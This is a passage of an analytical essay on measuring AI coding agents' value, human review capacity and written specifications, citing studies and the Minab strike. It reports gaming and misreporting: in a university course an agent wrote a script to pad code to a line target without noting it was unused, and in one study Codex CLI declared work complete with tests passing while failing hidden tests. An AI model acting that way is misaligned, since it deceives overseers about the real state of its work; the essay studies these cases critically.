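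There is still a reasonable case for keeping the metrics. AI tools change so quickly that a company waiting a year for outcomes would learn about tools it no longer uses. Low use can also be a sign that a team has had no training or can't get the tools to work with its code. The leaders use the numbers this way in their memo. They say managers should look at teams around the 10th percentile of AI use to find out why they use it so little, and at those around the 90th to check that delivery has risen to match. They call it "a finding, not a failing" when an engineer's work does not benefit from AI, and say the engineer should document why.

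The case against depends on how people will use this information. Tilo notes that the memo leaves open whether Amazon uses the metrics in formal reviews or promotions. Kirorank's users raised their scores even after Amazon had told them that tokens would not count. Engineers now read that the same numbers are appropriate to consider when thinking about their careers, which seems to me the memo's weakest point.

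### How to test the correlation

Amazon could test the correlation by comparing AI use with outcomes other than the amount of code, such as whether customers still use a feature after six months, how often changes cause outages, and how much repair the code needs in its first year. It could then give randomly chosen teams larger token budgets or extra training and compare their outcomes with other teams'. Without random selection, a strong team with plenty of work might both use more AI and deliver more, producing a correlation even if AI contributed nothing.

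To measure how pressure affects the metric, Amazon could show usage figures to managers in some departments and hide them in others. If high use predicted good outcomes only where managers could not see the figures, their monitoring would be making the metric unreliable. The heaviest users also need separate study because, in the earlier example of the ticketing fault, a metric with a correlation of 0.95 was useless among the highest scorers.

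In a Microsoft study, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) counted the *pull requests* (proposed code changes) that the company's engineers merged into its software from January to April 2026. They estimated what early adopters would have merged without the agents, based on the records of colleagues who never used them. Adopters merged about 24% more than this estimate (uncertainty range 14.5% to 33.7%). As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the agents had arrived three months earlier and, as they should, found almost no effect.

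Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared each engineer's weeks with one another. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days, and 50% more when they used one on five days or more, than in weeks without one. Amazon describes the same pattern, but Murphy-Hill and colleagues treat it as an association because people may use agents more in weeks when their tasks are easier. They also acknowledge that the number of merged pull requests is not the same as the value delivered, and that counting them rewards small, frequent changes. The study supports a link between AI use and throughput at a company that sells AI tools, but does not establish whether AI use is linked to better outcomes.

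### Measured speed and felt speed

Randomised experiments give better evidence on whether AI speeds up the work itself. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) collects the best-known experiments up to early 2025, and METR (2026) reports a later one of its own. The ranges in brackets are confidence intervals.

| Experiment | Effect of allowing AI tools |
|---|---|
| Laboratory exercise in the JavaScript language | Task finished 55.8% faster |
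| Field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, 4,867 developers | 26% more tasks completed |
| METR, early 2025, 16 experienced developers | 19% more time per task (2% to 39% more) |
| METR, from August 2025, 10 of the same developers | 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) |
| METR, from August 2025, 47 new developers | 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) |

The results differ partly because the studies involved different developers and different work. In the field experiments, less experienced developers gained the most. The 16 developers in METR's first trial worked on mature projects that they had known for five years on average. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the trial's design, which randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude models of the time.

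Those developers misjudged their own speed. According to *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%. A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but they thought it had taken 80.

METR believes that developers had become faster by early 2026, but considers its later figures very weak evidence of how much faster. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those in the trial held back some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without it. The trial therefore probably missed the tasks on which AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged people from taking part, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks its estimates are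 probably too low. Coding agents have improved considerably since then, so even a sound estimate from that trial would understate what they can do now.

The gap between felt and measured speed matters to any company that asks its staff whether AI helps instead of counting tokens. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of AI coding assistants. The findings were often positive, but more so when researchers asked for people's impressions than when they took measurements or tested the result statistically. Some surveys could hardly have produced a negative answer, because a developer who disagrees that "my productivity is improved" may mean that nothing changed or that things got worse.

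Wittig and colleagues also counted 187 different ways of assessing productivity and related effects, and a typical study used about five of them. METR's trials measured time per task, which is itself a measure of throughput. It doesn't capture the quality of code or the amount of testing and documentation, which some of METR's developers said differed depending on whether they could use AI.

### More code of unknown value

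Even if developers produce more, the extra output may not benefit anyone. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) summarises research by Demirer and colleagues, which found more new applications in software marketplaces but no matching rise in total use. This suggests that output should not be treated as value, though new applications may need time to find users. In another study it summarises, developers worked faster at first, but their code became more complex and stayed that way.

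The benefit can be even harder to see inside a company. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, July 2026) reports interviews with 20 people who build coding agents and a survey of 80 more. At one interviewee's organisation, AI had been writing about four million lines of code a year and was now projected to write fifteen million a month, 45 times as much. The AI was clearly doing something, but the interviewee knew of no way to convert lines of code into pounds and so could not tell how much value it had added.

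The same interviewee thought the number was still worth watching, but not worth using to manage anyone's performance. A sudden rise would be a reason to look more closely. About two thirds of the survey's respondents rated this approach effective. Some teams look instead at whether projects finish earlier, whether fewer people leave, or whether staff have more free time, which the interviewee called the "swimming-pool metric". These measures are closer to outcomes, but a company would struggle to show that AI had caused any change in them.

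Sixteen of the 20 interviewees said that agents had made their programming faster, and none reported a slowdown. They were judging their own speed, and they build such agents for a living. One interviewee added that a developer who generates a lot of code can look fast while slowing down the colleagues who have to review it.

### A target of 100,000 lines

*Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, de Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) describes a university course in Latin America that made the amount of code an explicit target. On 29 September 2026, the course gave 18 pairs of students a week to build and publish an application with coding agents. The assignment counted for 30% of the grade and required at least 100,000 lines of code, because the instructors wanted a project too large for anyone to write by hand.

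They had also tried to keep the students in charge. For each part of the application, a pair had to write a dated specification before the code existed. Each *commit* (a saved set of changes) had to name the agent that made it and the specification it followed, and the students had to save all their prompts.

Half the projects had fewer than about 11,000 lines. Three passed 100,000, and all three contained large amounts of generated code that the application never used.

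| Project | Lines counted | Filler | Lines left |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeliveryFast | 137,733 | 136,991 | 742 |
| Trim | 201,848 | 195,137 | 6,711 |
| UmbraTrail | 196,302 | 67,850 | 128,452 |

DeliveryFast's filler was mostly thousands of nearly identical functions that the application never called. Trim's was 13,000 tests that did not touch the application, including one that checked whether 179 was at most 1,000. UmbraTrail, a game, had 920 content files, copied from a few templates, that the game never loaded. By the time the students handed it in, UmbraTrail would have met the target without these files. The 18 projects total about 781,000 lines with the filler and 380,000 without it.

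The agents' role in this varied. A student on the DeliveryFast team told the agent that the project needed 100,000 lines and asked what to do. The agent suggested generating the code automatically, wrote a script to do it, and enlarged the output when asked again. It did not mention that the application would never use the code. UmbraTrail's agent warned that numbered files made only to reach the target would be "artificial inflation to deceive the academic metric", but the files were in the project a day later. Pinto and colleagues place the responsibility with the students, who had the incentive, and conclude that agents had reduced the effort of gaming the target to a single prompt.

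One team, ElectionOps, told its agent that the code's size must come from the application's features, not from artificial code. The team delivered 79,741 lines and missed the target. By line count alone, it did worse than a team with 742 lines of working code.

The specifications did not keep the students in control as intended. Agents committed 191 of the 277 specifications, or 69%, in one case when the whole prompt was "you can write the spec". Students declared three as handwritten, and the origin of the rest is unknown. Agents commonly draft the specification in specification-first methods, but the document then no longer shows what the student decided.

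Only 39% of all added lines came from commits that pointed to an existing specification. Two of the inflated projects, Trim (2%) and UmbraTrail (0%), pull this figure down, and the median project's share was about 79%. A high share doesn't guarantee useful output, since all of DeliveryFast's added lines could be traced to a specification and nearly all of them were filler.

UmbraTrail's team also forged its project history. On the day of the deadline, a student asked the agent for specifications that would appear to date from the start of the project. The team then replaced the original history, which had 39 commits and no specifications, with one that had 75 commits, 22 of which added specifications. Three of those were dated before the project existed.

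Most students did not know their own code well. Of the 33 who answered a survey, 58% said they could not explain any part of it to a colleague, and 55% could not change it without the agent. The median student had read 30% of the generated code before committing it. Some said the size target and the deadline left them too little time to review it. Students' estimates of their own share of the code were also unreliable, bearing no relation to what they had declared in their commits.

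The course was an extreme case because students had one week to meet a very high target, with a grade at stake. A company's engineers, by contrast, have colleagues and customers who notice when software does nothing. The researchers may also have missed some gaming, since they searched for repetitive or unused code and could easily overlook more varied padding. They found what they did because the course required a full record of the work. One commit message described an "absurd increase in the metrics", and the saved prompts showed how DeliveryFast's script was created. The researchers detected the forged history through an activity log kept by GitHub, the site hosting the projects, which the students could not rewrite.

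## When output arrives faster than people can check it

Suppose a coding agent makes an online shop's payment page load faster, partly by deleting a line that warned foreign customers their bank would charge them in another currency. Every test still passes, because nobody had written a test for that line, and no design document mentions it. A developer who reads the change may object that customers need to know what they will pay. Much of a system's purpose is never written down and survives only because people who know what the work is for notice when something is wrong and send it back.

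Human review depends on people having time to look. Volume targets make that time scarcer, but even without them, agents can produce work faster than people can review it, which weakens review without anyone deciding to remove it. Wiener worried about machines too fast to interrupt, whereas here a developer could easily stop any single change but has too many to check.

### Twenty changes a day and time for twelve

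Take a team with six hours a day for review. A careful review lasts 30 minutes, so the team can manage 12 changes a day, and its agents now produce 20. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.)

If the team keeps reviewing carefully, the backlog grows by eight changes a day. After ten working days, 80 changes are waiting, and the newest will wait almost seven working days for review. After 60 working days, the backlog is 480 changes and the wait is 40 working days. The team still releases only 12 changes a day, so the agents' extra output benefits nobody.

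The team could instead review all 20 changes and spend 18 minutes on each. Suppose a reviewer normally needs 15 minutes to work out what a change does and whether it works, then spends another 15 asking whether anyone would want it. The first step is hard to shorten, so only three minutes remain for the second. A 40% cut in review time per change therefore cuts the time for considering its purpose by 80%.

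Or the team could review 12 changes carefully and approve the other eight unread. Suppose one change in ten has a fault like the missing currency warning, and a careful reviewer catches four out of five. When the team produced 12 changes a day, it let through an average of 0.24 faulty ones a day, or about one every four days. Now it lets through 1.04 a day, because the eight unread changes add 0.8. Output has risen by two thirds, and the number of faults that reach customers has more than quadrupled. A team that can pick out the harmless changes will do better, but somebody has to read a change to know it is harmless, and the deleted warning would look like a minor edit.

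Of these options, the backlog is probably the least likely to last. Everyone can see it, and colleagues complain about the wait, but nobody sees the questions a reviewer had no time to ask. So reviews are likely to get a few minutes shorter each month. The team could also limit the agents to 12 changes a day, but that would give up the speed the company bought them for.

### What developers correct and what they let through

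Developers who interrupt a coding agent mostly do so because it has misunderstood what they want. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) reports an August and September 2026 survey of 203 developers who use such agents. 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. Asked for their reasons, 65% said the agent had misread the task or gone in the wrong direction, 54% that it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% that it had changed more than they requested. Only 34% stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky command. A company can block dangerous commands with a fixed rule, but it is much harder to write a rule that prevents misunderstanding.

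The developers most often wanted agents to pause on changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code (65%), and 57% wanted a pause when instructions were ambiguous. Developers who had stepped in because an agent misread a task were more likely to want a pause for ambiguous instructions (66%, against 40% of the others).

About 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review cannot match the pace of agent-written code, and half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Yet 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, so at least a fifth of respondents said they reviewed carefully and also agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up. Perhaps careful review no longer means reading every line, or perhaps some people overstated their care.

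Agents also ask permission to take actions, such as running a command or connecting to the internet, whose effects may never appear in the code. Wu and colleagues listed seven kinds of action, and 64% of respondents often approved at least one of them without looking closely. Careful code reviewers did this almost as often as everyone else (61% against 67%). Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do it than those who did not (70% against 43%), and heavier use of agents did not explain the difference. Quick approval can be reasonable for a familiar and harmless action, but developers who gave agents more freedom also tended to approve more kinds of action without looking closely.

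These are rough figures. Wu and colleagues found 124 of the respondents through social media posts and referrals, and 79 through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Nearly two thirds lived in the United States. The researchers discarded 380 of the 583 submissions, many because the respondent had finished implausibly fast, and they do not claim that the rest represent developers in general. The answers are also self-reported, and nobody counted how many mistakes the respondents caught or missed.

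### Reviewers who know the code less well

The gap can be far wider than 20 changes against 12. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) cites interviews by Lyu and colleagues. One participant said that a week's commits had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. Another described a backlog of pull requests because agents wrote code faster than people could review it. At, say, 300 lines an hour, reading 15,000 lines would take one person 50 hours, more than a working week.

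The number of careful reviews a team can do may also fall. Ferris and Bonilla cite *(Im)Paired Programming*, an experiment by Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) in which coding agents helped people finish a first task but left them understanding the code less well. When the participants later had to extend the code without an agent, most of the early advantage disappeared. The lost understanding matters more than the lost speed, which may not matter much in ordinary work because people would still have the agent. A developer who never knew why the currency warning was there will not notice that it has gone. If capacity falls from 12 reviews a day to 10 while output rises from 20 changes to 25, the backlog grows by 15 changes a day instead of 8.

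### The strike on a school in Minab

In military targeting, a missed error can kill people. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the United States and Israel began a war on Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. They had help from the Maven Smart System, which CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes as the Pentagon's flagship AI-enabled software platform. The data company Palantir is its main supplier.

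On that first day a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and Iranian state media reported 182. Fragments described by Just Security suggest the missile was American, because they are consistent with a Tomahawk and the United States is the only country in the war known to operate them. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

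Information about the cause therefore comes from press reports, many based on unnamed officials. They largely agree that American records were out of date and still treated the school as part of a naval base. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but flagged them in a tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff later reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. In July, US senator Kaine (2026) asked the defence secretary why the school had stayed on the list for years, a delay that the rush at the start of the war can't explain.

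Haste may explain why nobody caught the mistake at the end. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a July CNN report, Cohen writes that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency" in the rush to provide targets, and that it contributed directly to the strike. If so, more time might have helped, but only if the commanders had been willing to use it to check the intelligence they had been warned about.

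AI's role is less clear. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school as a target. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) states that the Pentagon's investigation found that AI-assisted targeting and outdated intelligence had both contributed. O'Connor notes that other outlets have cited US officials who blame over-reliance on AI. Accounts of Claude's role conflict. The Decoder reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest.

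Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*). Even if both statements are true, software that works as designed can still pass on an outdated record, and the person making the final decision can have too little time to make it well.

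A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but that average doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school, because many officers can review targets at once and Kaine's letter refers to target lists selected in advance. Overwhelmed people have also made such mistakes without AI. O'Connor recalls the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. To find out how much speed mattered, investigators would need to know how long the approving officers looked at the school, whether they were shown the warning, and whether officers rejected targets with the same warning more often on quieter days.

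Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, drew the clearest link to the missing purpose. He said the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. He also called the time for reviewing each target "exceedingly small". This is an informed outsider's opinion rather than a finding about Minab, but it fits O'Connor's account of the wider war, in which 13,000 targets were struck in a month and the fighting was still going on in November.

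### A healthcare platform whose owner could not read the code

Some people have to supervise software without reading it. Ferris and Bonilla studied one of them, an operator with no formal training in software engineering who used coding agents to build a scheduling, payroll and note-taking platform for a healthcare practice. They interviewed her twice in 2026 and examined six months of project records.

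She described each feature she wanted and approved the agent's plan before it wrote any code. The code then had to pass the project's tests and a review by a separate agent that had not seen the development conversation. She then tried it in a private copy of the system. Nothing reached the live platform without her approval, and the agents could not touch its data. When she confirmed a failure, she had the agent fix it and look for similar ones, and where it made sense the failure became a new test. She also recreated failures on purpose to see whether the tests would catch them, since she did not trust a test merely because it passed.

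Ferris and Bonilla compared these checks with four outside security references that had not been used to design them, and found that the checks had come to cover 69 of 84 items. They caution that this does not prove the platform is secure.

The clearest failures were in places the operator could not inspect for herself. She could try out a page but could not see whether a backup was usable. Several monitors confirmed that backup steps had run but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running and raised no alarm. A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result, so if 90 checks passed and ten never ran, it would have shown 100%. In the worst incident, a monitor wrongly classified a long job as failed and repeatedly attempted an automatic repair, which disrupted the platform.

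Everyone knew what the backups were for, but nobody measured whether they served that purpose. A better check would have been to restore a backup and open some of the records. Ferris and Bonilla conclude that adding another reviewer moved part of the oversight problem rather than removing it, because the operator then had to judge what each reviewer had looked at and what conclusions its verdict could support.

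This is a single case, and the operator helped design the process she described. There was no comparison project to show whether the checks reduced the number of defects.

### Whether AI reviewers can restore the balance

AI reviewers seem like a natural solution to the queue example, since they could read 2,000 changes a day as easily as 20. They work well when someone has stated what to look for. In Vaid's experiment, the rules were explicit and the AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat. If the payment page's specification requires a currency warning, an AI reviewer can check every change for it without the lapses that boredom causes in people.

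Engineers have dealt with a similar problem before. Ferris and Bonilla recall that when FORTRAN, an early programming language, began to replace handwritten machine code in the 1950s, checking every machine instruction became less practical. Engineers turned to other forms of assurance, such as proofs of correctness and standard test suites. But those methods checked programs against a definite standard, because the language's rules fix what each statement should do. A coding agent, by contrast, often starts from an incomplete request and has to infer the rest. Ferris and Bonilla also point out that it may modify its own tests.

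Without a stated requirement, an AI reviewer has to guess, though it may well guess correctly. A model trained on a lot of text about shops can probably predict that customers dislike surprise charges, and might flag the deleted warning. Its guesses are less reliable on questions the company has never settled, such as whether a refund counts as solving a customer's problem. If the reviewer approves the agent's choice on such a question, the company learns only that two models made the same guess. In the healthcare project, the builder and the agents that reviewed its changes were all Claude models, and Ferris and Bonilla acknowledge that the models may have shared blind spots.

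Disagreement between reviewers can be more informative. For difficult decisions, the operator asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the same question, without showing any of them the others' answers, and then decided for herself. If the models interpret a request in three different ways, the request is probably unclear, and someone should settle what it means before reviewing any code. Many of Wu and colleagues' respondents wanted a pause at ambiguous instructions, and this would give developers something close to it. Only 12% of respondents said they relied on another AI tool to review agent-written code.

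In the queue example, AI reviewers could take over the first 15 minutes of each review, in which people work out what a change does and whether it works. The team would then have 18 minutes for each of the 20 changes to ask whether anyone would want it, three more than before the agents arrived. Its reviewers would have to answer that question about code they had not worked through themselves. They would also have to keep their six hours of review time, which may be hard to defend to a manager who can see that the AI has already approved all 20 changes.

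## Stating the purpose in writing for builders and for the system

An AI reviewer can check every change to the payment page for a currency warning, but only after someone has written down that customers need one. People can write a purpose down for the team building a system, the model reading its instructions, or a separate program that decides what a running agent may do. The evidence that this helps is stronger in some of these cases than in others.

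### Asking why a requirement exists

*Goal-oriented requirements engineering* is a way of finding the purpose behind a list of requirements. An analyst asks why anyone wants a requirement, then asks the same about each answer until reaching a goal that people recognise as worth having.

Suppose the manager of a support desk for home routers asks for an agent that closes tickets faster. An analyst asks why, and the manager says the queue is long. When the analyst asks why that matters, the manager explains that customers wait four days for an answer while their routers don't work. Once the analyst knows that the goal is to get customers' routers working sooner, they can consider other ways to achieve it, such as a public page about known faults that would spare many customers from writing at all. It is sensible to stop at the highest goal that still rules out some designs. One more "why" would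 give "so that the company makes money", which is true of everything the company does and doesn't help anyone choose between designs.

Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, applies this method to AI agents using a notation called i* ("i-star"). It separates functional goals, or what a system does, from *softgoals*, or how well it does it, such as security or low cost. The analyst breaks each goal into required parts or alternatives, and marks how strongly each task helps or harms each softgoal. To use a tool, for example, an agent has to read the request, validate the details, carry out the action and return the result. Validating the details strongly helps security, while carrying out the action strongly harms both security and cost. Yu tried the method on an open-source agent framework of about 129,000 lines and found that some safeguards were missing and others were scattered.

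Softgoals let designers include qualities they can't measure, such as patience. On the support desk, "close the ticket after the first reply" would get a plus for speed and a double minus for patience. The diagram shows the manager that there is a choice to make before anyone builds the agent, though it won't settle how much patience the company should give up for speed.

### A specification for the support agent

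In *spec-driven development*, a team writes down what the software should do before any code exists, and that document takes precedence over the code. *Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026) describes the usual order. The team specifies the behaviour it wants, plans the technology and structure, and splits the plan into small tasks, which people or agents turn into code. The team then checks the code against the specification. GitHub's Spec Kit, a free set of tools, has a command for each of the three documents (the specification, plan and task list), and people review each one before the next step.

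Piskala's example is the request "Add photo sharing to my app", which leaves an agent to guess the file formats, the size limit and who may delete a photo. A specification settles these points in a few sentences. One for the router company's support agent might look like this (the details are illustrative):

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Customers whose router has stopped working get back online, or learn quickly and honestly that we cannot fix it. |
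| Acceptance criteria | The agent marks a ticket "solved" only after the customer confirms that the router works. A refund counts as a solution only if the customer asked for one or a repair has failed. |
| Exclusions | The agent does not handle billing disputes or advise on electrical faults. Nobody chooses between versions of it by tickets closed per hour. |
| Stopping | After two failed fixes, the agent hands the customer to a person. Building ends when the agent meets the criteria on 200 past tickets that its builders have not seen. |

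The plan might then let the agent propose closing a ticket but make closing it depend on the customer's reply. The tasks would include writing the confirmation message and counting failed fixes, and each would be linked to a line of the specification. If a coding agent adds a timer that closes tickets after a day without a reply, a reviewer can ask which line it serves.

Suppose a customer writes that her connection drops every evening. The agent suggests a restart and then a software update, but neither works. An agent rewarded for closing tickets would score well by sending her a link to a help page and closing hers. Under the specification, a person takes over after the two failed fixes, and the ticket stays open. A refund would count as a solution only if she asked for one or those fixes had already failed.

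The stopping condition for the build matters because a coding agent can keep proposing improvements for as long as someone pays for it, and people have to review them all. The specification template in *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), a case study of a developer working with AI, also includes a criterion for when the work is complete.

However, this specification has a serious flaw, because an agent that never marks a ticket as solved and never gives a refund meets both acceptance criteria.

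### Checking a specification against what its user meant

Gaps like this are a central problem in *intent formalisation*, which means translating what a user wants into statements that a computer can check. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, March 2026), an article from Microsoft Research, gives the example of the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. A language model typically writes code for the first meaning without asking which one the user wants.

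A user who wants the latter can state it at several levels of strictness:

- A *test* gives one example, such as that this list must produce 1, 3, 4.
- A *code contract* is a condition that the program checks each time it runs, for instance that every number in the result occurred exactly once in the original list.
- A *logical contract* puts the condition in a language such as Dafny, where a verifier can prove that the program meets it for every possible input.
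- A *domain-specific language* describes the behaviour so completely that a tool can generate correct code from the description.

Lahiri recommends tests for the points most open to misreading and full logical specifications where reliability matters most. Documents like Spec Kit's fall outside this range because they are ordinary prose, which no program can check mechanically.

Even a proof shows only that the code matches the specification. As Lahiri points out, only the user can judge whether the specification matches what they want. A computer can still help if the user supplies a few examples with the right answers. A specification is *sound* on those examples if it accepts all the right answers, and *complete* to the extent that it rejects wrong versions of those answers.

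One of Lahiri's examples is a specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats, and expert reviewers had rated it as strong. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the right answer is 2, 3. The specification accepts this answer and rejects 2, 5, but it also accepts 2 alone and even an empty result. Requiring every shared element to appear in the result rules out both of these wrong answers.

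The support agent's criteria have the same problem, since they restrict what the agent may call solved without requiring it to solve anything. The company could also require that at least eight in ten customers with a known, fixable fault confirm a fix within two days. An agent might learn to meet this new metric by pressing customers to say yes. The purpose at the top of the document would allow someone to recognise that as a failure.

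A stated purpose can also be too vague to exclude anything. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes, writes several candidate programs, finds an input for which they produce different outputs, and asks the user whether a particular output is right. In a small study with 15 professional developers working on benchmark problems, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The same approach could work outside programming. Colleagues who all agree with "help our customers" may well disagree about a customer whose router failed a week after the warranty ended, so a support manager could look at real tickets like hers that two readings of the purpose would treat differently.

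### Purposes that change and documents that go stale

Many developers would object that people find out what they want by using an early version. The manager may never think about expired warranties until the agent turns someone away. This is a good argument against writing a complete specification at the start, but a weaker one against writing any specification. Piskala's method expects revisions: when the code and the specification don't match, the team decides which is wrong. As Wiener's argument implied, a rough purpose is good enough to begin with where people can see mistakes early and undo them easily.

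Teams can commit to more or less continuing work on revising a specification. Piskala calls a project *spec-first* if the specification guides the first version and may then fall out of use. In a *spec-anchored* project, the team updates the specification and the code together, and tests reveal when the two no longer match. In a *spec-as-source* project, people edit only the specification and a tool regenerates the code. Piskala recommends the anchored form for most software in regular use.

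The method looks less orderly in practice. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom make tools for it. They also analysed Reddit discussions and 266 active software projects, drawn from a collection of 470,795 specification files. Practitioners used the method selectively, mainly for new features. They reported that agents were more reliable but that planning and review took more time. They mostly described checking code against the specification when they finished a change, and seldom afterwards.

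Many practitioners also put implementation details in their specifications. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that this may help agents but makes the documents go out of date sooner. A purpose is less likely to go out of date. If the company replaces its ticketing software, a line that names a field in the old database becomes misleading, but "Customers get back online" stays true. That is a reason to keep the purpose in a short document of its own.

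Agents can also write specifications, and they wrote most of those in the university course with the 100,000-line target. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that individual developers may benefit from the method because it makes them clarify what they want before they delegate. If so, developers who approve an agent's draft without reading it miss this benefit.

The risk of delegating the writing to an agent depends partly on what the agent writes. In research that Lahiri describes, conditions written by language models caught one in eight real bugs in a collection of large Java projects. People can test such a condition by running it against working and broken code. Delegating a statement of purpose is riskier because people can't test it this way.

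### What instruction files do to coding agents

Many teams keep a file of standing instructions, often called AGENTS.md, which a coding agent reads whenever it works on their code. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help by giving four coding agents 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such a file, and 300 tasks from better-known projects that had none.

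On the 138 tasks, the developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, and files written by language models lowered it by 2%. Either change could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of file was statistically significant. Model-written files raised costs by 20% or more, and developers' files by up to 19%. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026), a smaller experiment with two agents, also found no general benefit.

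The files did change how the agents worked. The agents used a given software tool 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise, and with the files they ran more tests and read more code. Many of the files included an overview of the project, but this didn't help the agents find the relevant code any sooner. A statement of purpose also had little to add, because Gloaguen and colleagues had rewritten the 138 task descriptions to specify the expected behaviour precisely and measured success by tests of that behaviour. The experiment therefore shows little about files that supply a requirement missing from the task.

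*Specification Before Generation* (Dhuri, 2026) tested that case, with the hypotheses and analysis registered in advance. Five models each wrote code for 50 tasks typical of finance, healthcare and insurance, once from the task alone and once from the task preceded by a 267-word text listing conditions the code must meet. For example, the code must not calculate money with the approximate decimals that computers use by default, and a repeated payment request must not take effect twice.

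Automatic checks found 148 defects without the text and 23 with it. The number fell for every model, from 44 to 9 for the weakest and from 12 to 4 for the strongest. The checks looked for the same faults the text warned against, so some improvement was to be expected. But the number of problems found by Bandit, an independent security scanner, also fell, from 53 to 11. On two tasks that already stressed time zones, no model made a time-zone error with or without the text. This fits the idea that the text helps by supplying what the task leaves out.

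The study has two important gaps. Dhuri did not test whether the programs worked, so the text could have made them safer but less useful. Dhuri also did not compare the text with an irrelevant one of the same length, or with an instruction to think first. Dhuri cites a study by Garg in which reasoning first, without any specification, reproduced much of the benefit on easy tasks. Transmission errors cut off 16 of the 500 programs, 14 of them written with the text, but leaving out the affected pairs did not change the result.

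A follow-up, *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026), filled part of the gap by testing a 278-word version of the text in small software projects. Four coding agents worked through multi-step tasks with the text included as a file, and hidden tests checked whether the software worked. Three agents scored within 2.5 points of their results without the file. The fourth, OpenAI's Codex CLI, fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. It passed every test with a neutral file of the same length, so the rules themselves probably caused the drop.

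Two of the rules conflicted on these tasks. One required agents to do exactly what the task specified, and the other required them to demand an *idempotency key*, a code that lets a program recognise a repeated request, which the tasks had not specified. Codex followed the rule about keys, while the other agents followed the task. In 11 of its 36 steps, Codex reported that the work was complete and all tests passed, although it had failed more than half of the hidden tests. Its own tests did pass, because it had written them for the requirement it had added.

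This time, no agent produced a fault of the registered kinds with or without the file, so it also had no defects to prevent. Each agent ran each project once, and Codex's 11 steps came from only four projects, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The hidden tests also followed Dhuri's own reading of the conflicting rules. Still, the case shows how a written requirement can do harm when it conflicts with another and nobody has decided which takes priority.

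### Reasons and rules in model specifications

The rule about keys came without a reason. If it had come with its purpose, which was to avoid charging a customer twice, Codex might have looked for a way to do that without refusing ordinary requests. Nobody has tested this, but cases like it make people want to give a model reasons as well as rules.

AI developers face the same choice for a whole model, whose future tasks they can't list. OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI ranks instructions by source, with its own first, then those of the company that builds a product, then the user's. It wants its models to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its wording, and to use context to work out goals the person hasn't stated. For agents that work on their own, it calls for an agreed scope that covers acceptable side effects and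 when the agent should check in.

Anthropic gives similar guidance in its constitution for Claude models, published in January 2026. Claude should interpret a request neither too literally nor too liberally, and should attend to underlying goals and unstated standards. If asked to make the payment page faster, Claude should therefore ensure that customers can still see what they will pay, but should not treat the request as permission to redesign the page. If Claude can't do a task as specified, Anthropic would rather it say so than bypass a safeguard to finish.

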